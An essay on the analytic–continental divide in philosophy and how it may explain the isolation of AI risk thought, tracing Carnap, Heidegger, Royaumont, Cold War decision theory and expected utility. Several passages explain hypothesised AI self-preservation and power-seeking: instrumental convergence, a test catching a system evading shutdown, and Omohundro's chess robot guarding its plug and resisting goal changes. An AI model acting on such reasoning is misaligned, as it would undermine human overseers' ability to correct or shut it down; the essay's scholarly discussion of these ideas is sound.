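# The analytic–continental divide in philosophy and the isolation of AI risk thought

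## The claim and the terms it needs

English-speaking philosophers usually divide Western philosophy since Kant into analytic and continental. Analytic philosophy dominates departments in the English-speaking world and emphasizes explicit premises, defined terms and logical tools. Continental philosophy includes several traditions, most of them French or German in origin, such as phenomenology, hermeneutics, critical theory and post-structuralism. Phenomenology describes how things appear in lived experience, and hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. Critical theory, the work of the Frankfurt School, examines how reason, science and the economy sustain domination. English-speaking readers associate post-structuralism with Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida.

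AI risk thought, which is much younger, consists of arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and of proposals for preventing that. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and adds that effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible, has heavily influenced it.

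By the time these writers began, European philosophers had been worrying about technology for half a century. In the decades after the Second World War, Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders all asked what modern machines and weapons do to human agency. The newer writers took almost no notice of them. Hecker's Cambridge doctoral dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), quotes Bostrom's 2009 remark that recent years had brought three serious books and one major paper on threats to humanity's existence. That count omits Arendt and Anders, though they had written about such threats. Scholars in other fields also neglected the new literature. Hecker found only two places where political scientists had mentioned it, both in passing, and thought most of the humanities and social sciences had done no better.

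Continental critics disagree about who is to blame for the isolation of AI risk thought. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, blames the risk writers for borrowing the word "existential" without discussing the existential philosophy it came from. *AI and Constitutive Power*, a 2026 essay in Naked Punch, blames humanities scholars for leaving the debate to engineers "whether out of disinterest or institutional or disciplinary inertia".

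One explanation for the neglect is the split between analytic and continental philosophy. This explanation combines two claims, and one could be true without the other.

The first concerns institutions. Departments train and hire within a tradition, journals choose referees from it, and funders back work they recognise, so neither side's books reach the other's reading lists. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe how the borders of a discipline shape what its members are expected to read, who works with whom and how they judge one another's research. Philosophy has such borders. According to The Philosophical Gourmet Report's *"Analytic" and "Continental" Philosophy*, part of a ranking of graduate programmes, every Ivy League university and every leading state research university in the United States has a philosophy department that overwhelmingly describes itself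 as analytic.

The second claim is that the two sides differ in style, meaning what they accept as an argument, and that this difference would stop even a reader with access to both literatures. For example, an analytic philosopher reading Heidegger looks for numbered premises and finds none. A reader of Heidegger who opens a paper on the probability of extinction wants to know when people began to treat the future as something to calculate, which the paper doesn't discuss.

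If institutions caused the separation, sharing a building or a grant should undo much of it, whereas if style caused it, the two sides will misunderstand each other even in the same seminar.

*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* contains an early objection that the rift between the traditions cannot explain the silence away, because researchers of existential risk call their field interdisciplinary and so should have examined its central word. The criticism is fair, but it settles little about causes, since the rift could still be why people did not read across the traditions, even if it is a poor excuse.

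### What the labels pick out

The term "analytic" refers to a way of working, while "continental" refers to a place. The philosopher Roberto Mordacci quotes Bernard Williams, the British moral philosopher, who joked that the distinction was like sorting cars into Japanese ones and ones with front-wheel drive. Gottlob Frege, Rudolf Carnap and Ludwig Wittgenstein, three founders of the analytic tradition, all came from the European continent. Some departments in Britain and the United States now specialise in continental philosophy, and analytic philosophers hold some of the leading chairs in the French-speaking world.

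In *The Emergence of the Concept of the Analytic Tradition*, Conant argues that analytic philosophers needed a single opponent, so they used "continental" for any philosophy after Kant that looked unlike their own. Nothing in these philosophies themselves explains why they belong together. An essay in the magazine The Philosopher likens continental philosophy to spaghetti and meatballs, an American dish that Italy does not have. This matters for the claim about neglect because continental philosophy was never a community that could collectively decide to ignore AI. Phenomenologists and critical theorists, for example, have often had little to do with one another.

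Conant thinks analytic philosophy is defined by a shared conception of how one ought to do philosophy, not by shared doctrines. G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell expected their new method to establish realism, Carnap expected it to support a form of empiricism, and many analytic philosophers now think it leads to scientific naturalism. At every stage, other equally analytic philosophers opposed the prevailing doctrine.

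Hanna, in *The Analytic-Continental Divide, and How to Transcend It*, takes the opposite view. Hanna is a fierce critic of the analytic tradition, with which about 80% of philosophers in two large surveys identify. Hanna attributes eight core doctrines to the tradition, while allowing for exceptions. The eighth is that rational human thinking consists of computations that a digital computer could also carry out. If Hanna were right about this, analytic philosophers would approach AI risk thought already convinced that a machine can think, and the split would be partly a disagreement about facts. Conant's account fits the history better, because analytic philosophers have disagreed about the computational theory of mind for decades, and those on both sides still count as analytic philosophers.

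That leaves practice as the basis for the divide. Williams (2021), in *Ethics, a matter of style?*, an introduction written for French readers in 1990, grants that the differences in writing are real. One familiar French style joins very abstract ideas to vivid particulars, for example by treating a change in contemporary manners as the expression of a whole conception of the self. Analytic ethics keeps to a middle level of generality and starts from everyday moral thinking. But Williams finds no principle underneath these habits and calls the result "a difference without a distinction". If he is right, the claim about style survives in a more modest form, because habits are enough to stop people reading each other. A philosopher therefore counts as analytic or continental by how they argue and whose questions they take up, wherever they live.

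### The vocabulary of AI risk thought

An existential risk, in the sense Bostrom introduced in the early 2000s, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under the second part of this definition, a future in which people live on forever as the wards of a machine might count as an existential catastrophe even though nobody had died. The definition also requires some idea of what humanity's potential is, and Bostrom writes of "desirable future development". Hecker's main complaint starts from this requirement. In Hecker's view, existential risk research turns the future into a technological optimisation problem, whereas the older authors would have wanted to argue about that first.

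Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise the usual case that AI poses such a risk as follows. As AI systems become more capable, they become more agentic, meaning they take longer sequences of actions towards their goals without human supervision. Their goals are then likely to conflict with human flourishing. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who survey the debate from outside, describe the resulting fear that power-seeking intelligences will seize control of critical infrastructure or of all of humanity.

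Two of Bostrom's theses support the inference that a highly capable AI could be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, a system built only to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. Neither thesis assumes malice or establishes how likely the danger is.

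For probabilities, AI risk thought relies on Bayesian reasoning, above all among the rationalists, the online community around the website LessWrong that treats it as a model for thinking in general. The basic notion is credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms. Credences must obey the laws of probability, so that the credences in all the exclusive possibilities add up to 1. And when evidence arrives, one drops every possibility that the evidence excludes and scales up the rest, in proportion, until they add up to 1 again. Bayes' rule puts the second norm in a formula, where H is a hypothesis and E the evidence:

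P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose someone has a credence of 10% that the next generation of AI systems will resist shutdown. Researchers then catch a present-day system evading shutdown in a test. The person thinks such a result had a 90% chance of turning up if the hypothesis is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. Before the test their credence therefore covered four possibilities:

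| | Test shows evasion | Test shows none |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | 9% | 1% |
| Hypothesis false | 27% | 63% |

The result rules out the right-hand column, leaving 9% and 27%, which add up to 36%. Since 9 divided by 36 is 25%, the credence rises from 10% to 25%.

A second person who agrees about every detail of the test but started at 1% reaches about 3% by the same arithmetic. Both people have reasoned without error. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors, where a prior is the credence someone holds before seeing the evidence. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians add further rules, which are controversial, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

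The best-known argument that beliefs should obey this arithmetic is about betting. A person with a credence of 75% in some statement and 30% in its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Anyone who buys both bets spends $105 and is certain to get back only $100. Critics reply that losing money is a practical fault, which need not make the beliefs unreasonable.

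Rationalists informally call a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe their p(doom). They see stating it as a way of being honest about uncertainty. Someone trained in hermeneutics, for whom understanding always starts from a historical situation, will ask where an initial estimate of, say, 10% came from, and subjective Bayesians have no general answer. Each reaction makes sense within its own tradition, as one would expect if the claim about style is right.

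### Other explanations, and what could decide between them

The split has at least four rivals as an explanation of the neglect.

- Language: philosophers who write in English mostly read English. Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy*, found that 97% of the citations in a sample from elite English-language journals went to works first written in English.
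- Money and geography: AI risk thought grew up in a few institutes, with support from technology fortunes such as that of Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and people cite the colleagues they meet.
- Speed of publication: AI researchers post papers and blog entries within days, and a scholarly book in the humanities takes years.
- Plain disagreement about facts: someone who thinks that human-level AI is impossible has little reason to join a debate about its dangers.

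Funding falls partly under the claim and partly under its rival, depending on why donors chose the people they funded. If donors chose analytic philosophers because they were analytic, their grants were part of the institutional barrier. If they funded anyone who shared their worry about AI risk, the isolation would have happened even without the analytic–continental divide.

Disagreement about facts is also hard to separate from the split. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a Heideggerian reading of machine learning, treats artificial general intelligence as a category error. For Heidegger, things matter to human beings because their time is limited, and a machine does not face death, so nothing can be at stake for it. This is probably partly a factual disagreement with Bostrom and partly a different idea of what intelligence means. The objection does not count against instrumental convergence,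 which requires a system that acquires resources effectively, whether or not it cares about them. Continental philosophers are also not the only people who have doubted AI risk without arguing the point at length, so Heidegger's influence cannot explain all of the silence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, report that scepticism of every kind has had little rigorous academic treatment, even the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from other problems.

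Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice. Historical and institutional records can show that a barrier existed and who paid for what, but not whom people would have read without it. Close comparison of texts can show different standards of argument, though the critic may pick the two passages that differ most. Surveys of experts measure beliefs about extinction, which helps with the factual rival but hardly at all with the others. Polemics are evidence of hostility only among the people who write them. Interviews and fieldwork record the reasons people give for their reading habits, but the groups are small and the reasons are given after the fact.

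Publication counts depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count. Schwitzgebel and colleagues sorted citations by original language, so Heidegger in English translation counts as foreign, and so does an analytic philosopher who writes in French. Their figure therefore cannot distinguish a language barrier from a barrier between traditions. Cases where the two sides did meet are better evidence for the claim about style, because the institutional barrier was already gone, but they are few and the people involved were unusual.

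No known study tests the claim directly. *Mind the Gap!* comes close in method, but it measures the distance between AI safety research, which centres on catastrophe and loss of control, and AI ethics research, which centres on injustice and present harms. AI ethics includes computer scientists and lawyers, many of whom have never read continental philosophers such as Adorno. A direct test would have to classify writers on technology by how they argue, count the citations between the groups, and compare that count with citations between fields that are equally far apart in language, funding and speed but have no similar history of dispute.

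## The historical record of the split in philosophy

In 1958 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle told a mostly French audience that a gulf had divided English-speaking from continental philosophy for three-quarters of a century. Ryle's own past makes this hard to believe. According to Daily Nous' *Collingwood and the Continental–Analytic Divide* (2019), he reviewed Heidegger's *Being and Time* respectfully, though with strong disagreement, soon after it came out, and became hostile only over the next thirty years. Historians now date the split much later than Ryle did, to between 1929 and the late 1960s.

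The date of the split matters for the question of neglect because it helps show why the two sides separated. A disagreement over what counts as an argument would support the claim about style, while separation by exile, hiring and money would support the institutional claim.

### Davos and the exiles of 1933

In the spring of 1929 the Swiss, French and German governments sponsored a university course in the Swiss resort of Davos. Its centrepiece was a public debate about how to read Kant, between Heidegger and Ernst Cassirer, the leading neo-Kantian of the day. Cassirer thought Kant had shown how the mind creates forms, including the exact sciences, that lead to universally valid truths. Heidegger thought Kant's real discovery was that human knowledge depends on time, and therefore on the fact that human beings are finite. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Peter Gordon's book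 on the debate, *Continental Divide*, quotes Gordon's description of it as "a fundamental contest between two normative images of humanity".

Carnap sat in the audience. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rebuild philosophy on modern logic and experience. Friedman, in *Carnap, Cassirer, and Heidegger*, approaches the analytic–continental split through this meeting. He argued in his earlier book *A Parting of the Ways*, as Sluga summarizes it in *Another Kind of Parting*, that the two traditions diverged sharply from a common neo-Kantian starting point. Friedman's account centers on a disagreement about logic. Carnap took the new mathematical logic as the framework for all objective thought, while Heidegger held that logic rests on something more basic in human existence.

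Hanna doubts that this disagreement was enough to cause the split. Heidegger's philosophy was no further from formal logic than John Dewey's pragmatism or Wittgenstein's later philosophy, and both of those coexisted easily with analytic philosophy after 1945. Hanna therefore dates the split to the years after the war and blames the politics of anti-fascism and anti-communism, a quarrel over the meaning of the exact sciences, and a struggle for control of departments. The comparison is good, but Dewey and Wittgenstein also taught at English-speaking universities, which may explain their acceptance as well as politics does.

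Other writers date the split to 1933. According to the Australian Book Review, the Davos debate disappointed those who expected a clash of titans, and the true parting came when the Nazis took power. Cassirer, who was Jewish, lost his post and went to England, then Sweden, then the United States, where he died in 1945. Heidegger joined the Nazi party and became rector of Freiburg University. Carnap left for America in 1935. Friedman also gives the emigration great weight, because it left Heidegger as the only one of the three still teaching on the continent. Colleagues who had argued with one another in German were now separated by an ocean and by language.

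### Carnap on "the Nothing"

Carnap (1932), in *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language*, argued that metaphysical sentences are meaningless rather than false. A fairy tale, by contrast, is false but understandable. Carnap thought a sentence could be meaningless in two ways. It may contain a word with no criterion of application. If someone says that some things are "teavy" and others are not, but that no observation could ever tell which, then "teavy" means nothing, whatever images the speaker associates with it. Or the sentence may combine meaningful words in a way that logic forbids, as in "Caesar is a prime number".

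His main specimen came from Heidegger's 1929 lecture *What Is Metaphysics?* Heidegger remarks there that science investigates beings and nothing else, asks "What about this Nothing?", and answers that "the Nothing itself nothings". Carnap reconstructed how ordinary grammar tempts a speaker into this:

1. Someone asks "What is outside?" and hears "Rain is outside." The question "What about this rain?" makes sense, because "rain" names something.
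2. Suppose the answer is "Nothing is outside." The grammar is the same, so "What about this Nothing?" looks like an equally good question.
3. In logical notation the second answer becomes ¬∃x Outside(x), which means "there is no x such that x is outside". The noun has disappeared into "not" and "there is". No name remains for the follow-up question to be about.
4. "The Nothing nothings" uses the missing name as a subject and adds an invented verb. To say that the Nothing exists is worse still, because it affirms the existence of something whose definition denies it.

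Carnap anticipated the objection that Heidegger's "Nothing" might stand for an emotional state, since Heidegger writes that anxiety reveals the Nothing. The logical errors would then vanish. Carnap rejected this reading because Heidegger introduces the term in the phrase "beings and nothing else", where "nothing" is plainly the ordinary negation, and then immediately asks about "this Nothing". Carnap added that Heidegger openly accepts the conflict with logic and concludes that logic must give way.

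Heidegger's defenders answer that Carnap misread the lecture's purpose. Heidegger wanted to describe what happens in anxiety, when everything a person ordinarily cares about stops mattering to them, and to argue that people can deny things only because they already have some acquaintance with this loss. On this reading, the odd verb names an experience, and the conflict with logic is the lecture's thesis. Wittgenstein, whose account of meaning Carnap borrowed, told members of the Vienna Circle in December 1929 that he could well imagine what Heidegger meant by being and anxiety. The defence answers the charge of gibberish, but it is weaker against Carnap's point about the opening, where Heidegger does move from the ordinary word to the special one without argument. Kienzler, in *Carnap's Conception of Philosophy*, considers the attack out of character and one of the few places where Carnap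 "did not try to give his opponent a fair chance".

Carnap soon gave up part of the basis for his attack on Heidegger, which assumed a single correct logical language in which nobody could write Heidegger's sentences. Late in 1932, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tolerance, Metaphysics, and Meta-Ontology*, he adopted a principle of tolerance, under which people may build any logic they like if they state its rules. He still called metaphysical sentences pseudo-sentences, but he never found a precise test to separate them from scientific ones. By 1963 he accepted that much metaphysics had been preparatory work for science, and his examples were Aristotle, Leibniz, Kant, Peirce, Whitehead and Dewey, but not Heidegger.

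Carnap's 1932 doctrine was too broad to explain why AI risk writers ignored Heidegger, because it also applied to ethics. Carnap held that a sentence calling something good either reports an empirical fact or asserts nothing. By that test, Bostrom's phrase "desirable future development" is as suspect as Heidegger's "the Nothing". Analytic philosophers who write about extinction abandoned the doctrine long ago, so if it affected what they read, it did so through its effect on Heidegger's reputation.

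English readers got that reputation second-hand. Vrahimis (2012), in *Was There a Sun Before Men Existed?*, compares Carnap's paper with the summary that A. J. Ayer published in *Language, Truth, and Logic* in 1936. Carnap had studied Heidegger closely and knew the German debates behind him, while Ayer showed few signs of having read him. Carnap's title used the word "overcoming" for what he meant to do to metaphysics, a word with Nietzschean overtones, and Ayer turned it into "elimination". No English translation of Carnap's paper appeared until 1959, so until then readers without German had only Ayer's cruder version. The language barrier therefore explains part of what people usually attribute to doctrine.

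### Royaumont and its legend

Vrahimis attributes the first recorded statement of the divide to the writer Georges Bataille. After a lecture in Paris in January 1951, Ayer argued in a bar until three in the morning with Bataille, the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the physicist Georges Ambrosino about whether the sun existed before human beings did. The conversation was friendly, but Bataille told an audience the next day that an "abyss" separated English philosophy from French and German.

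In April 1958 Ryle, Ayer, J. L. Austin, P. F. Strawson, W. V. Quine and others went to the abbey of Royaumont, north of Paris, to explain analytic philosophy to a largely French audience. The chapter *Royaumont* in the textbook *Analytic versus Continental* reports that everyone involved described the conference as a failure, and it agrees with Simon Glendinning that the divide became substantial in the 1950s. In the best-known anecdote, Merleau-Ponty asks, "Aren't our programs the same?" and Ryle answers, "I hope not!"

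The exchange did not happen that way. In *Royaumont Revisited*, Overgaard (2010) went back to the published transcript and found that Merleau-Ponty had asked whether Ryle still followed the programme of Russell and the early Wittgenstein. Ryle replied that he hoped not. The false version comes from the preface to the proceedings, and later writers copied it. Ryle was arrogant all the same. His paper mocked Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and when the Husserl scholar H. L. Van Breda protested, Ryle replied that he cared little whether the caricature resembled its subject. Yet in the same paper he said that his book *The Concept of Mind* could pass for "a sustained essay in phenomenology".

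Overgaard thinks the two sides were closer than they realised. Strawson said that the use of words is the philosopher's only point of contact with "conceptual reality", by which he meant the facts about our concepts. Van Breda took him to mean that people have contact with the world only through language, and objected that philosophers want to understand the world we live in. The French and Belgians kept asking how the analysis of ordinary language differed from what dictionary-makers do. J. O. Urmson answered that philosophers look for the "logical rules" of usage, but admitted that he did not find the notion very clear.

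Marion (2018), in *Was Royaumont merely a dialogue de sourds?*, blames both sides for the lack of understanding at Royaumont. The translation was so poor that Quine gave up on it and switched to French. Many of the hosts still thought analytic philosophy meant the abolition of metaphysics, a programme its leaders had already dropped, and Van Breda told Ayer that many continentals had no real interest in his philosophy. Marion also points out that nobody had planned a confrontation of schools. The participants used "continental" as a geographical word, no philosopher based in Germany attended, and phenomenologists were a minority among the French. But he disagrees with Overgaard about how close the two sides were, arguing that if they had been close, the meeting should have produced some understanding.

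The Royaumont conference could test the claim about style because it brought both sides together. The participants misunderstood each other, but much of the misunderstanding came from ignorance, which separate institutions would produce whatever the style of argument. The Belgian Leo Apostel and the Dutch logician E. W. Beth, who knew the analytic literature, joined the discussion without trouble, and Austin praised Apostel's critical paper.

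### Hiring in America

The best evidence for the institutional claim comes from *The Analytic Turn in American Philosophy* (Verhaegh 2025), which draws on the archives of Princeton, Yale and Columbia between 1940 and 1970. Until about 1965, these departments' letters and reports contrast "scientific" with "humanistic" philosophers and hardly ever mention a divide between analytic and continental philosophy. In the 1950s, the chairmen at Princeton and Yale tried to keep a balance of approaches.

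The academic job market then gave analytic philosophy an advantage in the United States. The number of American students rose from 2.6 million in 1949 to 8 million in 1969, and departments competed for the few graduates trained in logic or the philosophy of science. The salary of Carl Hempel, a logical empiricist at Princeton, rose from $12,000 to $23,500 in ten years, while prices rose by 19%. Administrators treated market value as a measure of quality. Princeton hired about a dozen people in the early 1960s, all of them analytic philosophers or specialists in the philosophy and history of science, and by 1969 it led the national ranking. Yale kept its humanistic approach and fell from second place to thirteenth between 1957 and 1982.

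"Continental" became a useful category at Princeton in the late 1960s, when students began to demand courses on existentialism and political philosophy. The department renamed its "Recent Philosophy" course "Recent Continental Philosophy" and made two appointments, and in 1970 its chairman described the result as a compromise between "intellectual excellence" and student expectations. Verhaegh argues that anticommunism had earlier kept Marxists and existentialists out, but that it cannot explain the analytic turn, because the same universities kept hiring humanists throughout the 1950s. His records cover only three rich American departments, so they are weak evidence about Oxford, where Bostrom later worked.

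### Derrida, Searle and Sokal

Marion credits Royaumont with arousing French interest in Austin, a result its critics overlook. Austin had studied how people do things by speaking, such as promising or marrying. In a 1971 lecture, Jacques Derrida criticized him for setting aside words spoken on a stage or in a poem as "parasitic" on serious speech. Derrida argued that a sign works only if others can repeat it without its author and outside its original setting. He concluded that the possibility of quotation is part of every promise, and that no speaker's intention can wholly control what the words do.

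An English version appeared in the journal *Glyph* in 1977, together with a reply by the American philosopher John Searle, a student of Austin's. Searle argued that Austin had only postponed the stage cases, as a matter of research strategy, and that repeatability is what allows speakers to express their intentions. In an answer several times as long, Derrida quoted most of Searle's text and called him "Sarl", the French abbreviation for a limited company. Searle later refused to let his reply appear in the book that collected the exchange.

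Searle and Derrida could read each other and both knew Austin's work, so a lack of access cannot explain why their exchange failed. Searle took Derrida's playfulness for evasion, and Derrida took Searle's brisk summaries for a refusal to read, as we would expect if the claim about style is right. Readers turned the exchange into a conflict between schools, although Searle had opened by denying that it was a confrontation between two traditions and Derrida thought himself close to Austin in many respects.

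Academic politics kept the quarrel going. When Cambridge proposed an honorary degree for Derrida in 1992, a group of philosophers wrote to *The Times* that his work "does not meet accepted standards of clarity and rigour". The signatories included the Austrian Rudolf Haller and the German Hans Albert, who had taken part in the German dispute over positivism that began in 1961, so the two sides were not divided by geography even then.

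Four years later the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in the American cultural studies journal *Social Text* that presented quantum gravity as a social and linguistic construct. He then announced that it was a parody full of deliberate nonsense. Many scientists took this as proof that French theory was a fraud, but it was weak evidence because *Social Text* did not use outside referees and its editors were not philosophers. Sokal himself conceded that little followed from the mere fact of publication. His later book with the physicist Jean Bricmont makes a better case, because it documents misuses of mathematics and physics by Jacques Lacan, Julia Kristeva and others. Those misuses have no bearing on phenomenology or critical theory, or on whether Heidegger was right about machines.

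### Technology as a topic

None of these quarrels was about technology, which Heidegger made a central topic for continental philosophy with his 1953 Munich lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*. He argued that the essence of technology is not itself technical. Modern technology, in his view, is a way in which things appear to people as stock to order, store and use. A hydroelectric plant makes the Rhine appear as a supplier of water pressure, whereas an old wooden bridge lets it remain a river. He called this way of revealing things *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing". He worried less about lethal machines than about people coming to see themselves as stock and forgetting that anything could appear otherwise.

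Four of Heidegger's former students, Günther Anders, Hannah Arendt, Herbert Marcuse and Hans Jonas, published major books on technology between 1956 and 1979. Jonas came closest to later thinking about risk, arguing that where human survival is at stake, one should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. Heidegger's ideas also reached AI research through the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

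No specialism in English-speaking departments covered the topic. Philosophers of science studied how theories relate to evidence, and moral philosophers took up single applications such as nuclear deterrence. When Van Breda pressed Strawson at Royaumont about human relations with the world, Strawson gave a reason for leaving the rest alone: "Can't we simply leave all that to the psychologists?" On this view, how machines affect people's lives is a question of fact for historians and social scientists. By contrast, the Yale chairman John E. Smith proposed in 1962 that his department ask about science "and about its place in the modern world". Within two years four of his colleagues, most of them analytic philosophers, had left for Pittsburgh.

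The contrast has prominent exceptions. Cassirer published an essay on technology in 1930, the year after Davos. Otto Neurath, an economist and a leader of the Vienna Circle, ran a planning office in revolutionary Bavaria in 1919. In 1928 he asked whether a society should conserve its coal or spare its workers. He argued that the answer depends on how far water and solar power will develop and on whether people fear that a later generation will freeze, and that no single unit of measurement can settle it. Neurath was weighing the interests of future people decades before Bostrom, but he rejected the common scale that most calculations about existential risk rely on. Bertrand Russell, a founder of analytic philosophy, spent his last decades warning that nuclear weapons could end the human race, although he did so as a campaigner and few of his colleagues treated those writings as philosophy.

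Mario Bunge, an Argentine physicist and philosopher who despised existentialism, treated technology as a philosophical subject. In 1966 he distinguished scientific laws, which are true or false, from technological rules, which are effective or ineffective. "Water boils at 100°C at normal pressure" is a law, and "to boil water, heat it to 100°C" is a rule. Since a rule can work even when the theory behind it is wrong, practical success does not prove the theory. In the 1970s he called for a "technoethics" that would hold engineers responsible for what they build.

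Analytic philosophers could write about technology in their own manner, and some did it well, but the subject had no place in their departments. Neurath died in 1945. Verhaegh cites research by Don Howard and George Reisch on how logical empiricism, the philosophy of the Vienna Circle, lost its political engagement in Cold War America and became a project in applied logic. Bunge's 1966 paper appeared in *Technology and Culture*, a journal for historians.

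## Cold War decision science and its European critics

Some of the logicians who fled Europe in the 1930s later worked for the RAND Corporation, a California research institute funded by the US Air Force. Olaf Helmer had studied in Berlin under Hans Reichenbach, an ally of the Vienna Circle, and by the 1950s he was designing war games in RAND's mathematics division. RAND and the universities around it developed a science of decisions. Continental philosophers attacked this science, or something close to it, in the 1960s, and formal arguments about AI risk use some of its mathematics. If the critics were addressing the same work that these arguments draw on, they examined the foundations of AI risk thought decades before the field existed.

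### Cold War rationality

Paul Erickson, Lorraine Daston and four other historians describe Cold War decision science in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013). Their publisher, the University of Chicago Press, summarizes the science's picture of rationality as "optimizing, formal, algorithmic, and mechanical". The historians' project page at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science includes game theory, nuclear strategy, Bayesian decision theory and operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics) in the science. These fields flourished between Hiroshima and the early 1980s, with lavish funding and under the threat of human annihilation.

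The historians contrast this rationality with an older idea of reason that included judgement, such as seeing which rule fits a case or that none does. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, explains the change through the standard criteria for a computable procedure. Such a procedure has a finite set of exact instructions, always gives the same result in a limited number of steps, and can be carried out without a machine by a person who need not understand it. Theorists could therefore apply one notion of a "rational actor" to business firms, chess players, the mafia, computers and nuclear superpowers. Amadae concludes that the theory leaves no distinction in principle between human beings and artificial intelligences. That goes a little too far, since a test of whether choices are consistent can apply to both without implying that they are alike in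 any other way.

### Expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the central theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. Amadae illustrates it with a traveller who can have either a trip to Singapore for certain or a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of London and an 80% chance of Cairo. Suppose the traveller likes London best and Cairo least. This ranking does not settle the choice, because it leaves open how much better London is than Singapore. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the gap by means of further choices:

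1. Give London, the best outcome, a utility of 1, and Cairo, the worst, a utility of 0.
2. Raise the chance of London on the ticket until the traveller no longer minds whether they get the ticket or Singapore. Suppose this happens at 60%.
3. Singapore then has a utility of 0.6.
4. To value any ticket, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. The original ticket is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, so the traveller should take Singapore.

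Given these numbers, the traveller must also prefer a ticket with equal chances of London and Singapore, which is worth 0.8, to one with a 75% chance of London and a 25% chance of Cairo.

The theorem applies to anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two options, and their preferences never run in a circle. Whenever they rank three options, some lottery between the best and the worst is as good to them as the middle one. Mixing the same chance of a further outcome into two options never reverses their preference between them. Such a person chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, whether or not they calculate it.

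Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known, as they are for a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, dropped that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Someone who would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a coin toss, for the same prize, thinks rain is more than 50% likely, and comparing rain with lotteries at other odds narrows down the probability. Savage's method gives probabilities even to events that have never happened, which both nuclear strategists and writers on extinction need.

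The ideas behind RAND's decision science were older than RAND. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli multiplied probabilities by utilities in 1738, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to infer both from a person's choices. RAND's circle supplied money and computers, and applied the ideas to nuclear war.

### From ultraintelligent machines to 10¹⁶ lives

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, wrote the earliest text that AI risk writers regularly cite. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine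 would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The abstract of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," a sentence that later writers often leave out. Good was therefore recommending the machine, though in 1998 he wrote that "extinction" should perhaps replace "survival". The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces his acknowledgements, in which he mentions talks in 1962 and 1963 and thanks a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon.

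Good therefore belonged to the world of Cold War research, but his argument relies only on a premise about what machines could do, not on expected utility. He was also a Bayesian of the kind later common among rationalists. Gizmodo reports that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* links Good directly to the rationalists, since it begins by quoting his definition.

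The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro used von Neumann's theory directly in a 2008 talk at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Competitors in business and evolution exploit such inconsistencies, but only those they discover. An AI that can redesign itself could look for all of them in advance and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. Omohundro concluded that such systems would come to behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

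He then asked what a maximiser would do if its only goal were to win at chess. A robot that expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but sees a 10% chance that someone will unplug it, can expect 900 wins if it does nothing. If guarding the plug takes the time of five games, it can expect 995 wins by doing so, and it therefore guards the plug. The same reasoning favours acquiring money and computing power. It also favours preventing changes to its goal, since a robot that also played checkers would play less chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, writes that the robot would behave "like a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

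Critics inside the community have questioned whether the theorem predicts how AI will behave. *AI prediction case study 5*, posted on LessWrong, objects that the theorem shows only that agents who do not maximise expected utility are open to exploitation, not that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. A system might never meet anyone who exploits its inconsistencies, or might lose less to them than it would by redesigning itself. The objection is sound, but the chess robot's reasoning still applies to any system that already pursues a goal consistently. The community itself acknowledges the idea's ancestry, which LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* traces from von Neumann's economics through Omohundro to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

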